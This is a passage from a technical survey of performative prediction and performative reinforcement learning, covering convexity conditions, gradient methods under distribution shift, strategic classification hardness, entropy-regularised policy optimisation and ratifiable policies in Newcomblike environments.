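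Moving downhill on the performative risk would find this optimum, because the risk falls steadily as the level rises from 0 to 10. But if the platform can also promote a second product line, which we represent by negative levels down to −10, the risk peaks at x = −5. A platform that starts at −6 and moves downhill then ends at −10, where the risk is 0 and no small change lowers it.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that the performative risk has curvature of at least μ − 2εβ if the loss has curvature μ and smoothness β, the response has sensitivity ε, and a condition called mixture dominance holds. The performative risk is therefore convex whenever ρ = εβ/μ is at most one half, which is half the threshold for retraining to converge.

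To see where the factor 2 comes from, take a single parameter and write the risk as Risk(θ, D(φ)), where φ is the model that produced the data. Setting φ = θ gives the performative risk, whose second derivative has three parts:

1. The second derivative in θ is at least μ, by the curvature of the loss.
2. The second derivative in φ is at least zero, by mixture dominance.
3. The mixed derivative counts twice and is at least −εβ, because the data move by at most ε per unit of φ and the gradient by at most β per unit of data.

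In the promotion example the three parts are 1, 0 and −2ε.

Mixture dominance requires that, for any models θ, θ′ and θ₀ and any weight α between 0 and 1,

Risk(θ₀, D(αθ + (1 − α)θ′)) ≤ α·Risk(θ₀, D(θ)) + (1 − α)·Risk(θ₀, D(θ′)).

Deploying a blend of two models must not produce worse data than the two models produce on average. For promotion levels from 0 to 10, this means the average response must rise in a straight line or flatten out. The condition fails if demand accelerates, for example because a product spreads by word of mouth. If r(x) is the average response, the second derivative of the performative risk is 1 − 2r′(x) − x·r″(x). At x = 5, with a slope of only 0.1 that grows by 0.2 per unit of promotion, this equals −0.2, so even a weak response can make the risk nonconvex if its slope grows quickly.

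These conditions are restrictive because they concern the response to every possible model, and data from one deployment cannot confirm them. But the risk can stay convex even when the response is strong. Suppose z follows a normal distribution with mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The performative risk is ½(ε − 1)²θ² + ½, which is convex for every ε, even ε = 3, where retraining triples θ in each round and diverges. The risk stays convex because the squared loss curves upwards in the data as well as in the model, whereas the promotion loss is linear in the data.

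Even a convex performative risk is hard to minimise if the learner does not know the response, because the slope of the risk depends on how the data will move. Derivative-free methods estimate the slope by deploying slightly altered models. With d parameters, they need about d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk, or a million for d = 10 and Δ = 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* reports a test on a simulated credit market with a strong response (ε = 100, far above the convexity threshold). The derivative-free method never reached useful accuracy despite extensive tuning, and gradient-based retraining barely improved after 10,000 samples. A method that first fitted a model of the response did only slightly worse than when the response was weak.

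### What a stationary point guarantees

With a neural network, retraining itself is no longer well defined, because the loss on a fixed data set can have many minima. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, therefore replaced stability with a condition on the gradient. Let g(θ) be the average gradient of the loss at θ on data from D(θ). The model θ is δ-stationary performatively stable if

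‖g(θ)‖² ≤ δ,

and exactly so if δ = 0.

At an exact stationary point, gradient training on the model's own data does not change the model. If the loss is convex, the model is also performatively stable. Without convexity, the model may fit its own data poorly. In the earlier counterexample with z = θ and loss 1 − (z − θ)², every model is an exact stationary point but has the highest possible loss on the data it produces.

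Stationarity also does not limit the performative risk, because g, like retraining, leaves out the model's effect on the data. In the promotion example with ε = 0.6, g is zero at the stable level of 2.5 but 3 at the optimum.

Finding a stationary point is also harder than in ordinary training, because g need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, the average response is (a − b, a + b), and the loss is half the squared distance between model and response. Then g = (b, −a), which is perpendicular to (a, b), so gradient steps circle the stationary point at the origin and drift slowly outwards.

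### Why gradient training stops short

Li and Wai analysed the simplest procedure, in which the learner deploys the current model, draws one data point, takes one gradient step and deploys again. They measured progress by the loss on the latest model's data, so the measure changes with every deployment. Let γ be the step size, σ the standard deviation of the gradient noise, and L_z the maximum change in the loss per unit change in the data.

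1. A step lowers the loss on the present data by about (γ/2)‖g‖².
2. The model moves by about γ(σ + ‖g‖), so the data move by at most ε times as much.
3. This movement of the data can raise the loss by up to L_z·εγ(σ + ‖g‖).

Progress is certain only while the gain exceeds the possible harm. After T steps of size 1/√T, a model drawn at random from those deployed satisfies

E‖g‖² ≤ 4(Δ₀ + βσ²/2)/√T + 4L_z·ε(σ + L_z·ε),

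where Δ₀ is the initial risk minus a lower bound on the loss. The first term vanishes with time but the second remains. With ε = 0.1 and every other constant equal to 1, the first term takes 360,000 deployments to fall to 0.01, and the second stays at 0.44. Noise accounts for 0.40 of this, so averaging many data points per step would help. Li and Wai also proved that taking many gradient steps between deployments reduces the remaining error to order ε².

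The bound requires either a finite L_z, or a bounded loss combined with a stricter measure of sensitivity. It does not require ρ to be below 1, so it still holds when the response is strong, but the remaining error may then be too large for the bound to be useful.

In simulations with 800 data points and a linear classifier, the squared gradient fell rapidly and then levelled off, at a higher value when the response was stronger. For a neural network trained on the Spambase collection of 4,601 emails, this final value hardly depended on the strength of the response. Li and Wai suspect this is because of how they modelled spammers' reactions.

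### Removing the noise

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, removed the part of the error that noise causes. Their method assumes a fixed population of n people or other units. From time to time it deploys a snapshot model θ̃, observes everyone and computes the full average gradient g(θ̃). For each step after that, it observes one randomly chosen person i under the current model θ and moves against

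v = ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ) − ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̃) + g(θ̃).

If person i has an unusually large gradient under θ, it is usually large under θ̃ too, so the subtraction cancels most of the noise. This estimate is right on average in ordinary training, but it is biased here because zᵢ reflects the current model while g(θ̃) comes from the population's response to the snapshot.

This bias stays small enough for the average squared gradient to fall in proportion to 1/T, down to an error of order ε² + ε⁴ that does not depend on the noise. However, the learner must observe the whole population at each snapshot. The number of gradient evaluations grows slightly faster than n/δ, compared with 1/δ² for the simpler procedure. Ignoring constants, SPRINT-SVRG therefore needs fewer gradient evaluations for 5,000 people only if δ is below about 1/5,000.

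Xie and colleagues compared the two procedures on four data sets with simulated responses. In the credit and email data, people changed their features to get a better score. In the image data, classes with a high loss became rarer, as if badly served users were leaving.

| Data | Model | Response strengths | Squared gradient of SPRINT-SVRG compared with the simpler procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 credit records | Two-layer network | 0.01, 0.2, 0.4 | Lower at 0.01 and 0.4; similar by the end at 0.2, after a worse start |
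| 4,601 emails (Spambase) | Two-layer network | 40, 60, 80 | Lower at all three |
| About 12,000 images of digits (MNIST) | Two-layer network | 20, 50, 80 | Lower at all three |
| 50,000 images of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional network | 20, 50, 80 | Lower at 50 and 80; still large at 20, after a worse start |

Accuracy on held-out credit records and emails was similar or better. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is limited because each setting on the full data set had only one run. On the credit data, the variation between three random seeds was large relative to the gap between the methods. Computing the snapshot from 256 or 512 records instead of the whole population made little difference on the credit and MNIST data, which matters for platforms that cannot observe everyone.

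Xie and colleagues leave the goal of completely removing the remaining error to future work. A simple example shows that this needs further assumptions. Let θ be any real number, let the data point be z = εθ, and let the loss be sin(z − εθ). The loss is smooth and bounded, and L_z is 1. On current data, a small increase in θ always appears to lower the loss, because g(θ) = −ε for every model. But z shifts by the same amount as εθ, so the loss never changes. Since every model has a squared gradient of ε², no algorithm can find one with a smaller value. If θ is limited to a bounded range, there is always a model that no permitted small step appears to improve, although finding it can be PPAD-hard under strong feedback.

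### Conditions on predictions instead of parameters

Common losses are convex in the prediction even when they are not convex in a network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses this convexity to recover a guarantee of full stability. The result assumes that people respond only to the predictions f(x), so two networks with different parameters but identical predictions produce the same data.

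The distance between two predictors, ‖f − f′‖, is the root mean square difference of their predictions on the original population. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which compares two probability densities p and p′ through the average of (p′/p − 1)² under p. Their result requires four constants:

- s limits the response: the χ² divergence between the data of f and f′ is at most s‖f − f′‖².
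- C limits how much the response can hide differences between predictors: the squared distance on the original population is at most C times that on any population a deployed model produces.
- μ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction.
- M is the largest gradient of the loss in the prediction.

Retraining converges to unique stable predictions if √(Cs)·M/μ is below 1 and the set of available predictors is convex. The proof resembles the one for weak feedback. Let h and h′ be the predictors that retraining produces from f and f′. Because the loss is curved, μ times the squared distance between h and h′, measured on the data that deploying f produces, is at most the change in the average gradient in the direction from one to the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most M√s·‖f − f′‖ times the distance between h and h′. Dividing by μ and this distance, then converting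 back to the original population, which adds a factor of √C, shows that h and h′ are at most √(Cs)·M/μ times as far apart as f and f′. For squared error, ½(f − y)², with predictions between 0 and 1, M and μ are both 1, so the condition is Cs < 1.

Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set, because the average of two networks' predictions may require a larger network to represent. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues proved convergence only to a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier. The result also assumes that each round finds the best network for the current data, which ordinary training cannot ensure.

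The χ² divergence also excludes some simple responses, because it is infinite if people move to feature values that were previously impossible, however small the move. The conditions suit responses that make existing cases more or less common. In one such model, a social media platform rejects posts with a probability that depends on the prediction, and users whose posts are rejected draw new values for the features that are easy to change. Mofakhami and colleagues proved that this process meets their conditions, and networks trained on real data with this simulated response became stable.

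### Following the slope of the true objective

To look for low performative risk instead of stability, a gradient method must include the effect of the model on the data. Gao and Liu (2025), in *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, do this for problems with an opponent. In their loan example, a bank chooses a classifier x and the opponent chooses weights y that emphasise the applicants with the highest losses, while applicants alter their features in response to x. The bank wants to minimise

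Φ(x) = max over y of E[ℓ(z; x, y)], with z drawn from D(x, y).

Gao and Liu assume the data equal a function ψ(x, y) plus noise that does not depend on the decisions. The slope of the loss in x then has two parts, the direct effect of x and its effect through ψ. Their algorithm estimates ψ from the data while it optimises and uses the latest estimate to compute the second part.

Their convergence proofs assume that ψ is linear. If the objective curves downwards in y, the algorithm finds a point where the slope of Φ is at most τ in slightly more than 1/τ⁴ gradient evaluations. If the objective is merely concave in y, the bound rises to 1/τ⁸ and applies to a smoothed version of the slope. For τ = 0.1, the two bounds are about 10,000 and 100 million evaluations, ignoring constants. Such a point accounts for the response, unlike a stationary performatively stable one, but it may be only a local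 minimum or a saddle point. This kind of method can also get stuck at the promotion level of −10 in the two-product example.

### Searching the whole space of models

Finding a global optimum requires information about distant models. A standard bandit algorithm deploys a model, observes its average loss, and assumes that nearby models have similar losses. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, showed that a learner can do much better because it sees the data and knows the formula for the loss. After deploying θ, it can compute the loss of any other model θ′ on the same data. Only the movement of the data remains unknown, which gives

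|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ L_z·ε‖θ − θ′‖.

A bandit algorithm has to use the wider bound

|PR(θ′) − PR(θ)| ≤ (L_θ + L_z·ε)‖θ − θ′‖,

where L_θ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the model.

Suppose the platform in the promotion example knows that ε is at most 0.01, can choose any level from 0 to 10, and has so far tried only x = 0, where it observed an average response of 1. Since L_z is 10, the risk at any level x lies within 0.1x of x²/2 − x. The risk at x = 0.9 is therefore at most −0.405, and every level below 0.46 or above 1.74 is certain to be worse than 0.9, so one deployment has ruled out almost nine-tenths of the range. The bandit bound, with L_θ at least 9, does not rule out any level. If ε may be as large as 0.6, neither bound rules out any level after the first deployment.

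The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues repeats this reasoning, with allowances for sampling error, and deploys only models that might still be optimal. It needs no convexity, and the loss may vary with θ in any way. Measured against the performative optimum, its regret after T deployments is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2))·(L_z·ε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, which describes how quickly the number of distinguishable near-optimal models grows at finer resolution. It is at most about the number of parameters, and smaller if the risk rises steeply away from the optimum. The algorithm is also guaranteed to end with a model whose risk is within Δ of the lowest after (L_z·ε)^d/Δ^(d+2) deployments, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows this number for Δ = 0.1, with losses scaled between 0 and 1.

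| Zooming dimension d | L_z·ε = 0.1 | L_z·ε = 0.5 | L_z·ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | about 1 billion | 1 trillion |

If the response is too weak to change the loss by more than the desired accuracy, dimension hardly matters. When the response is stronger, the guarantee is useless for all but the smallest models. Extra structure can avoid this growth with dimension. If the model shifts the data linearly, a variant of the algorithm has regret of order √T, also without requiring convexity.

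### When even a local optimum is hard to find

These bounds count deployments and leave out the computation needed to choose the next model. In strategic classification, that computation can be intractable even when the institution knows exactly how everyone will respond. The institution wants to accept qualified applicants and reject the rest, so it publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each type of applicant. Applicants then imitate an accepted type if they gain more from acceptance than they lose by changing.

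Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters proved in 2016 that finding the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is PLS-hard to find even a local optimum, which is a rule that cannot be improved by changing the decision on a single type. PLS is a class of local search problems in which every step improves the objective, so the search must end, but it may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows an efficient shortcut in general.

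Their proof starts from a network of points joined by weighted edges. The task is to divide the points into two groups so that moving no single point would increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. Anagnostides and colleagues turn this into a classification problem:

1. Each point becomes an unqualified type of applicant. Each edge becomes a qualified type and a more common unqualified type that can imitate it.
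2. The institution rejects both edge types, because accepting the qualified one would let in the unqualified one.
3. The qualified edge type can also imitate the point at either end of its edge. It gets in if the institution accepts at least one of them.

Suppose the institution gains w when the qualified type of an edge of weight w gets in, and loses half the total weight of a point's edges when it wrongly accepts that point. An edge with one accepted end then contributes w − w/2 = w/2. An edge with two accepted ends contributes w − w = 0, and an edge with none also contributes 0. The institution's net gain is therefore half the total weight of the edges between accepted and rejected points, so a locally optimal rule solves the original problem.

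The proof assumes that the institution can decide on each type separately, and it uses specially constructed imitation costs, so it does not show that a simple credit score with a few weights is hard to optimise. It also concerns exact local optima, whereas the gradient methods for neural networks guarantee only a point where the slope is small, which is a weaker requirement.

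## What changes when the policy alters both rewards and transitions?

Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision per case, a policy makes a sequence of decisions, and each action affects which situations come next. If the environment also responds to the policy as a whole, retraining can fail in a new way, because a plan that was feasible when the learner made it may no longer be feasible after deployment. Known methods restore convergence, and in one case reach an optimum, by adding a penalty or bonus to the reward, but the proofs often require this term to be large enough to outweigh the original reward.

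### Decision processes that respond to the policy

Suppose a Markov decision process has S states and A actions. In state s, the learner takes action a with probability π(a | s) and receives a reward r(s, a). As before, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward k steps ahead count γᵏ times as much as one now. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

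Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. Let V(π′; π) be the value of following π′ in the environment that π produces. A performatively optimal policy π maximises V(π; π), and a performatively stable one satisfies

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ. For instance, a could be recommending an unfamiliar programme and b a familiar one. The more often the policy recommends unfamiliar programmes, the more viewers tire of them and welcome familiar ones. Whenever θ is positive, b earns more than a, so retraining ends at θ = 0 with a reward of ½ per step. But the average reward is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = ¼.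 With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy earns 0.525 per step.

### Why the feasible set moves

With several states, it helps to describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The value is then the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a), which is linear in d. We can recover the policy by dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s. Not every d is possible, however, because visits to a state must come from somewhere. If p₀ is the distribution of the starting state, then for every s

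Σₐ d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a)·P(s | s′, a),

where the second sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a.

These equations change when the transitions change, but not when only the rewards do. Suppose a journey starts on an open road, and at each later step the road is blocked with probability q, whatever the driver does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of blocked steps is 9q, so it is 1.8 for every feasible plan when q = 0.2. If deployment raises q to 0.5, the number must be 4.5, and none of the earlier plans remains feasible.

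The earlier proof that retraining converges under weak feedback no longer applies when the policy also alters transitions. The proof requires that the learner can move a little from either of two retrained models towards the other, but here one retrained plan may be infeasible in the environment for which the other is best.

Mandal and colleagues solve this with a penalty and a change of variables. They subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the value, then attach a price h(s) to each state's equation and let the learner violate the equation at that price. Once the best d for given prices is known, only the prices remain to be chosen. This is the dual problem, and its feasible set never moves, because a price can be any real number whatever the transitions are. The argument then runs as follows:

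1. A change in d moves the rewards by at most ε_r times as much, and the transitions by at most ε_p times as much.
2. The penalty gives the dual problem curvature, so these shifts move the best prices only a limited distance.
3. The best prices determine the best d, so the limit carries over to the next occupancy measure.

Retraining converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

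With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million, while no policy has a value above 10. A learner with a penalty this large almost ignores the rewards and spreads its visits as evenly as the environment allows. Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the result falls short of the unpenalised optimum. This bound goes to zero as the environment's response weakens, but in this example, with four actions and ignoring constants, it is about 160,000.

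In simulations, much smaller penalties worked. One agent steered a shared figure across a grid towards a goal, while other agents could give up some reward to overrule its moves. After each retraining, the others adjusted to the new policy, and a parameter set how sharply they did so. With a penalty of λ = 1, retraining settled when the adjustment was smooth but not when the sharpness was 200. At a sharpness of 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it settle faster. When the first agent learned from sampled trajectories, it ended near the stable policy, and closer to it with more samples.

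In ordinary performative prediction, a lender can score any classifier on the loan records it has collected. A policy's records, however, contain nothing about actions the policy never takes, so the guarantee for finite data assumes that the deployed policy has some chance of taking every action that the best policy for the new environment would take.

### Many states and corrupted data

The threshold for λ grows with the number of states, which can be very large in applications. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) therefore describes each state-action pair by m features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Retraining again converges for a large enough penalty, but only if the transitions respond weakly enough to the policy. The limit on their sensitivity is proportional to (1 − γ)², and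 increasing the penalty cannot compensate for exceeding it.

With m features and the other constants treated as fixed, the number of samples needed per round for accuracy δ is of order m⁵/((1 − γ)²δ⁴). This is about 100 billion for 10 features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. The formula does not contain the number of states, but another condition makes m depend on it. Policies with different occupancy measures must collect different feature totals. If every state is visited, a policy over S states and A actions has S(A − 1) independent probabilities, so m totals can distinguish all policies only if m is at least S(A − 1). With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that means at least 3,000 features. The theorem therefore covers linear structure, but it does not allow a few features to represent a large problem.

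Data from deployed systems may also include deliberate falsehoods, such as ratings from fake accounts. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) allows an adversary to replace a fraction of the observed rewards and next states with arbitrary values. For each entry of the gradient in d, the method finds the median over the samples, discards the fraction farthest from it and averages the rest. It also mixes some random exploration into each policy, because the proof requires every action to keep occurring in every state.

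Robust retraining leaves a lasting error proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction, so four times as much corruption doubles the error. In a simulation on an 8×8 grid with 1% corruption, larger false rewards made ordinary retraining fluctuate more but hardly affected the robust version. More frequent corruption harmed both. Retraining still settled with λ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, although the proof would require a λ above 200 billion even if ε_r were only 0.1 and the transitions did not respond at all. The proved threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much penalty a given application needs.

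### Reaching an optimal policy

All these methods aim for a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method for finding an optimal one. The method adds a bonus of −λ log π(a | s) to each reward. The average bonus is λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and log A if it chooses each of the A actions with equal probability.

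Let V(π) be the performative value including the bonus. Its gradient ∇V(π) counts the policy's effect on the environment. Let c be the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. Chen and Huang proved that for any two policies π₀ and π₁

V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + (1/c)·max over π of ∇V(π₀)·(π − π₀) − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖².

The maximum is the greatest first-order improvement available from π₀. If it is zero and μ is not negative, no policy is better than π₀. The learner can then find a global optimum by local search, even though V is not concave. In optimisation theory, this property is known as gradient dominance.

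The proof blends the occupancy measures of two policies:

1. In a fixed environment, the blend earns exactly the average of the two rewards. But it behaves more randomly than the two policies do on average, so it gains an extra entropy bonus proportional to λ‖π₁ − π₀‖².
2. If the transitions respond, the blended policy no longer produces the blended occupancy measure. This costs at most a multiple of ‖π₁ − π₀‖² that grows with the strength of the response.
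3. If the rewards respond too, there is another cost of the same form.

The constant μ is the gain in the first step minus the costs in the other two, so it plays the part of curvature.

Following ∇V requires its value, which depends on the unknown slopes of the environment's response. Chen and Huang estimate it by trial. They draw a random direction u of length 1 whose entries sum to zero in each state, so that the probabilities still sum to one. They then deploy π + ηu and π − ηu for a small η, measure both values and compute

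S(A − 1)·[V(π + ηu) − V(π − ηu)]/(2η)·u.

The average over many directions approximates the part of the gradient that matters for policies. The trial policies must not have negative probabilities, and the entropy bonus again helps prevent this. Its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so a policy that no small change improves must give every action at least some minimum probability. The search can therefore stay among policies that meet this minimum.

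The update is a Frank–Wolfe step. The learner moves its policy a small fraction of the way towards one that, in each state, gives the action with the largest estimated gradient all the probability except the required minimum for the others. Getting within δ of the best value takes about 1/δ⁴ policy evaluations, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, or 10,000 for δ = 0.1. In practice, each evaluation means deploying a policy, waiting for the environment to respond and measuring the value to an accuracy of order δ².

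Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulation with 5 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward of an action equalled the probability with which the policy took it, and the transitions also depended on the policy. Retraining and the new method both started from an equal mix of actions. Retraining stayed there because every action then earned ¼ and none looked better than the others. The new method raised the value substantially, both with and without the bonus. It used 1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations, with two evaluations per direction. These 802,000 evaluations are feasible in a simulator but not in a deployed system.

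The starting policy also shows that the optimality theorem does not apply to this test. This policy, an equal mix of actions, earns ¼ per step plus a bonus of 0.69, for a total of 0.94. A policy that takes the same action 90% of the time in every state earns 0.81 plus a bonus of 0.22, for a total of 1.03. Yet no small change to the equal mix improves the total to first order, so the theorem's inequality cannot hold with μ ≥ 0. The algorithm still moves away from the equal mix because a Frank–Wolfe step covers the same fraction of the distance to a corner however small the estimated gradient is. The test is evidence that the method can beat retraining, but it does not establish that the final policy was optimal.

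### When the regulariser has to dominate

The condition μ ≥ 0 means that the entropy bonus must outweigh the environment's response. If only the rewards respond, a large enough λ always satisfies the condition. If the transitions respond, raising λ may not help, because the amount lost in the second step of the proof also grows with λ. For a problem with 5 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, Chen and Huang's formula for μ is negative for every λ unless ε_p is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

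A large λ also changes what the learner is optimising. Suppose two actions have fixed rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy with the bonus takes the better action 88% of the time at λ = 0.5, but only 55% of the time at λ = 5. In general, optimising with the bonus can reduce the actual reward by up to λ·log A/(1 − γ). In Chen and Huang's simulation, this bound is 13.9, and the highest possible total reward is 20.

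The one-state example of Mandal and colleagues shows the distortion when the condition does hold. With ε = 0.2 and γ close to zero, the condition requires λ to exceed about 1.13, and the table uses λ = 1.2.

| Policy | Probability of action a | Actual reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, without bonus | 0 | 0.5000 |
| Optimal, without bonus | 0.25 | 0.5250 |
| Stable, with bonus | 0.462 | 0.5071 |
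| Optimal, with bonus | 0.464 | 0.5066 |

The policy with the optimality guarantee captures only about a quarter of the possible gain. It earns slightly less than retraining with the same bonus, because it maximises reward and randomness together.

If μ is negative, Chen and Huang's result still implies that a policy that no small change improves is within |μ|·S of the optimum. In the five-state problem with ε_p = 0.1, this bound exceeds a million on a scale that ends at 34, so it is too large to be useful. The method then only finds a policy that is locally good when its effect on the environment is included, much as gradient methods do for non-convex losses. Lowering λ brings the objective closer to the actual reward but loses the guarantee sooner.

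### Policy gradients that include the response

A learner that knows how the environment responds can calculate the gradient instead of estimating it by trial. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, extended the standard policy gradient formula in this way. Let Gₜ be the discounted reward observed from step t onwards, minus its expected value in the state at step t. The gradient is the expected sum over all steps t of

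γᵗ·[Gₜ·∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Gₜ·∇log P_π(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + ∇r_π(sₜ, aₜ)].

The first term is the usual one, which makes successful actions more likely. The second shifts the policy towards making high-return transitions more likely, and the third shifts it towards raising the rewards themselves. Ordinary methods omit the last two. The weight Gₜ has to be the observed return, as in the algorithm of Basu and colleagues. Their theorem instead uses the action's average advantage, but the second term would then always average to zero, because the next-state probabilities sum to one under every policy.

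The convergence guarantee is weak. For one family of smooth responses, Basu and colleagues proved that the method comes within δ + R/(1 − γ) of the optimum if rewards lie between −R and R. But all values lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so the R/(1 − γ) term alone is half the range. For general smooth responses, the corresponding term is proportional to the strength of the response, so the bound is useful only when the response is weak.

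The measured results are better than the bound. In a gridworld simulation with 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations, the method reached an average value of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus. Repeated retraining stayed near 0, although its policy had almost stopped changing. A retraining method designed for gradually shifting environments did not improve much either. Basu and colleagues point out that this gridworld is the only benchmark for performative reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends.

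### Newcomblike environments and ratifiable policies

Many reinforcement learners do not retrain in rounds or account for the environment's response to them. They keep a running estimate of how well each action turns out and usually take the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines how such value-based learners behave in the long run when rewards and transitions depend on the policy.

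The motivating example is a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. If it picks a style at random each day, other drivers behave the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. Once people know the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, which makes careful driving slower and removes some of its safety benefit.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still uses the puzzle. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which choice the policy will randomly produce. If the agent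 takes one box with probability p, the average reward in their simplified version is 10p for taking one box and 5 + 10p for taking both.

For any fixed probability p of taking one box, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the optimal policy always takes one box and earns 10. A value-based learner compares the actions under its current policy, so it favours taking both boxes and moves towards p = 0, where it earns 5.

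Bell and colleagues proved a general result about learners that take the apparently best action with a probability that tends to 1, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. Such a learner can converge only to a *strongly ratifiable* policy, in which every action taken is the best one available given that policy. The term comes from philosophers who hold that a rational decision must still look best once the agent has made it.

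Ratifiability is essentially performative stability. In a fixed environment, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when each of its actions is best, given that the same policy chooses all later actions. A strongly ratifiable policy meets this condition in the environment it produces, so it is stable. Conversely, a stable policy is ratifiable in every state it visits. Retraining and value-based learning also fail for the same reason, because neither accounts for how a different policy would change the environment.

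The result depends on continued exploration, because a learner that stops trying some actions may never discover that they look better. It can then converge to a policy that is only *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that the actions it does take are equally good. Every policy that takes a single action in each state is weakly ratifiable, including the one that always takes one box. A learner that explores less can therefore end up with the better policy, but only by luck.

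A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, staying earns 10(1 − p) and fleeing to Aleppo earns 10p. The only ratifiable policy is p = ½, which is also optimal. A learner that always gives most of the probability to one action cannot converge to p = ½, so it cannot converge to any policy.

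Learners that shift between actions more gradually do better, but not always. A softmax learner gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and increasingly favors the highest-valued action over time. In a variant of Death in Damascus whose ratifiable policy is to flee two-thirds of the time, such learners reliably found that policy if this shift was slow enough. But Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner almost surely never converges in a three-action problem they constructed. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, simulated learners cycled through the actions in ever longer periods. Bell and colleagues suspect that these cycles never end but have not proved it.

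Game theory also shows how hard it is to find a stable policy without a penalty, a question Mandal and colleagues left open in 2023. Bell and colleagues note that if the opponent in a symmetric game always adopts the learner's policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players with known payoffs, so finding an exactly stable policy is hard even with a single state. Multiplying all payoffs by a small positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged, so weakening the response does not remove the difficulty. It only makes approximate stability easier, because there is less to gain from deviating.

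### Large state spaces, neural policies and abrupt responses

Chen and Huang's guarantee assumes that every policy spends at least a share c of its time in every state. With a million states, c is at most one millionth, and the environmental response that the guarantee permits shrinks with the square of c. The linear theory doesn't make this assumption, but it needs at least as many features as states if there are two or more actions. No theorem yet guarantees an optimal or stable policy using resources that depend only on a short description of a large environment.

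For neural policies, even the existence of a stable policy is uncertain. The proofs require any blend of two occupancy measures to correspond to another available policy in the same environment, which may not hold for networks of a fixed size. Mandal and colleagues say the first step is to establish when a stable policy exists. The theorem of Bell and colleagues covers learners whose value estimates come from a neural network, provided the estimates become accurate. It restricts where such a learner can converge but does not guarantee convergence.

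If the response has jumps, there may be no stable policy, as in the earlier threshold example, and no optimal policy either. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only if p is greater than ½. The agent then earns 10 + 5(1 − p) if p is greater than ½ and 5(1 − p) otherwise. Its earnings rise as p falls toward ½, but it loses the 10 when p reaches ½, so no policy is optimal.

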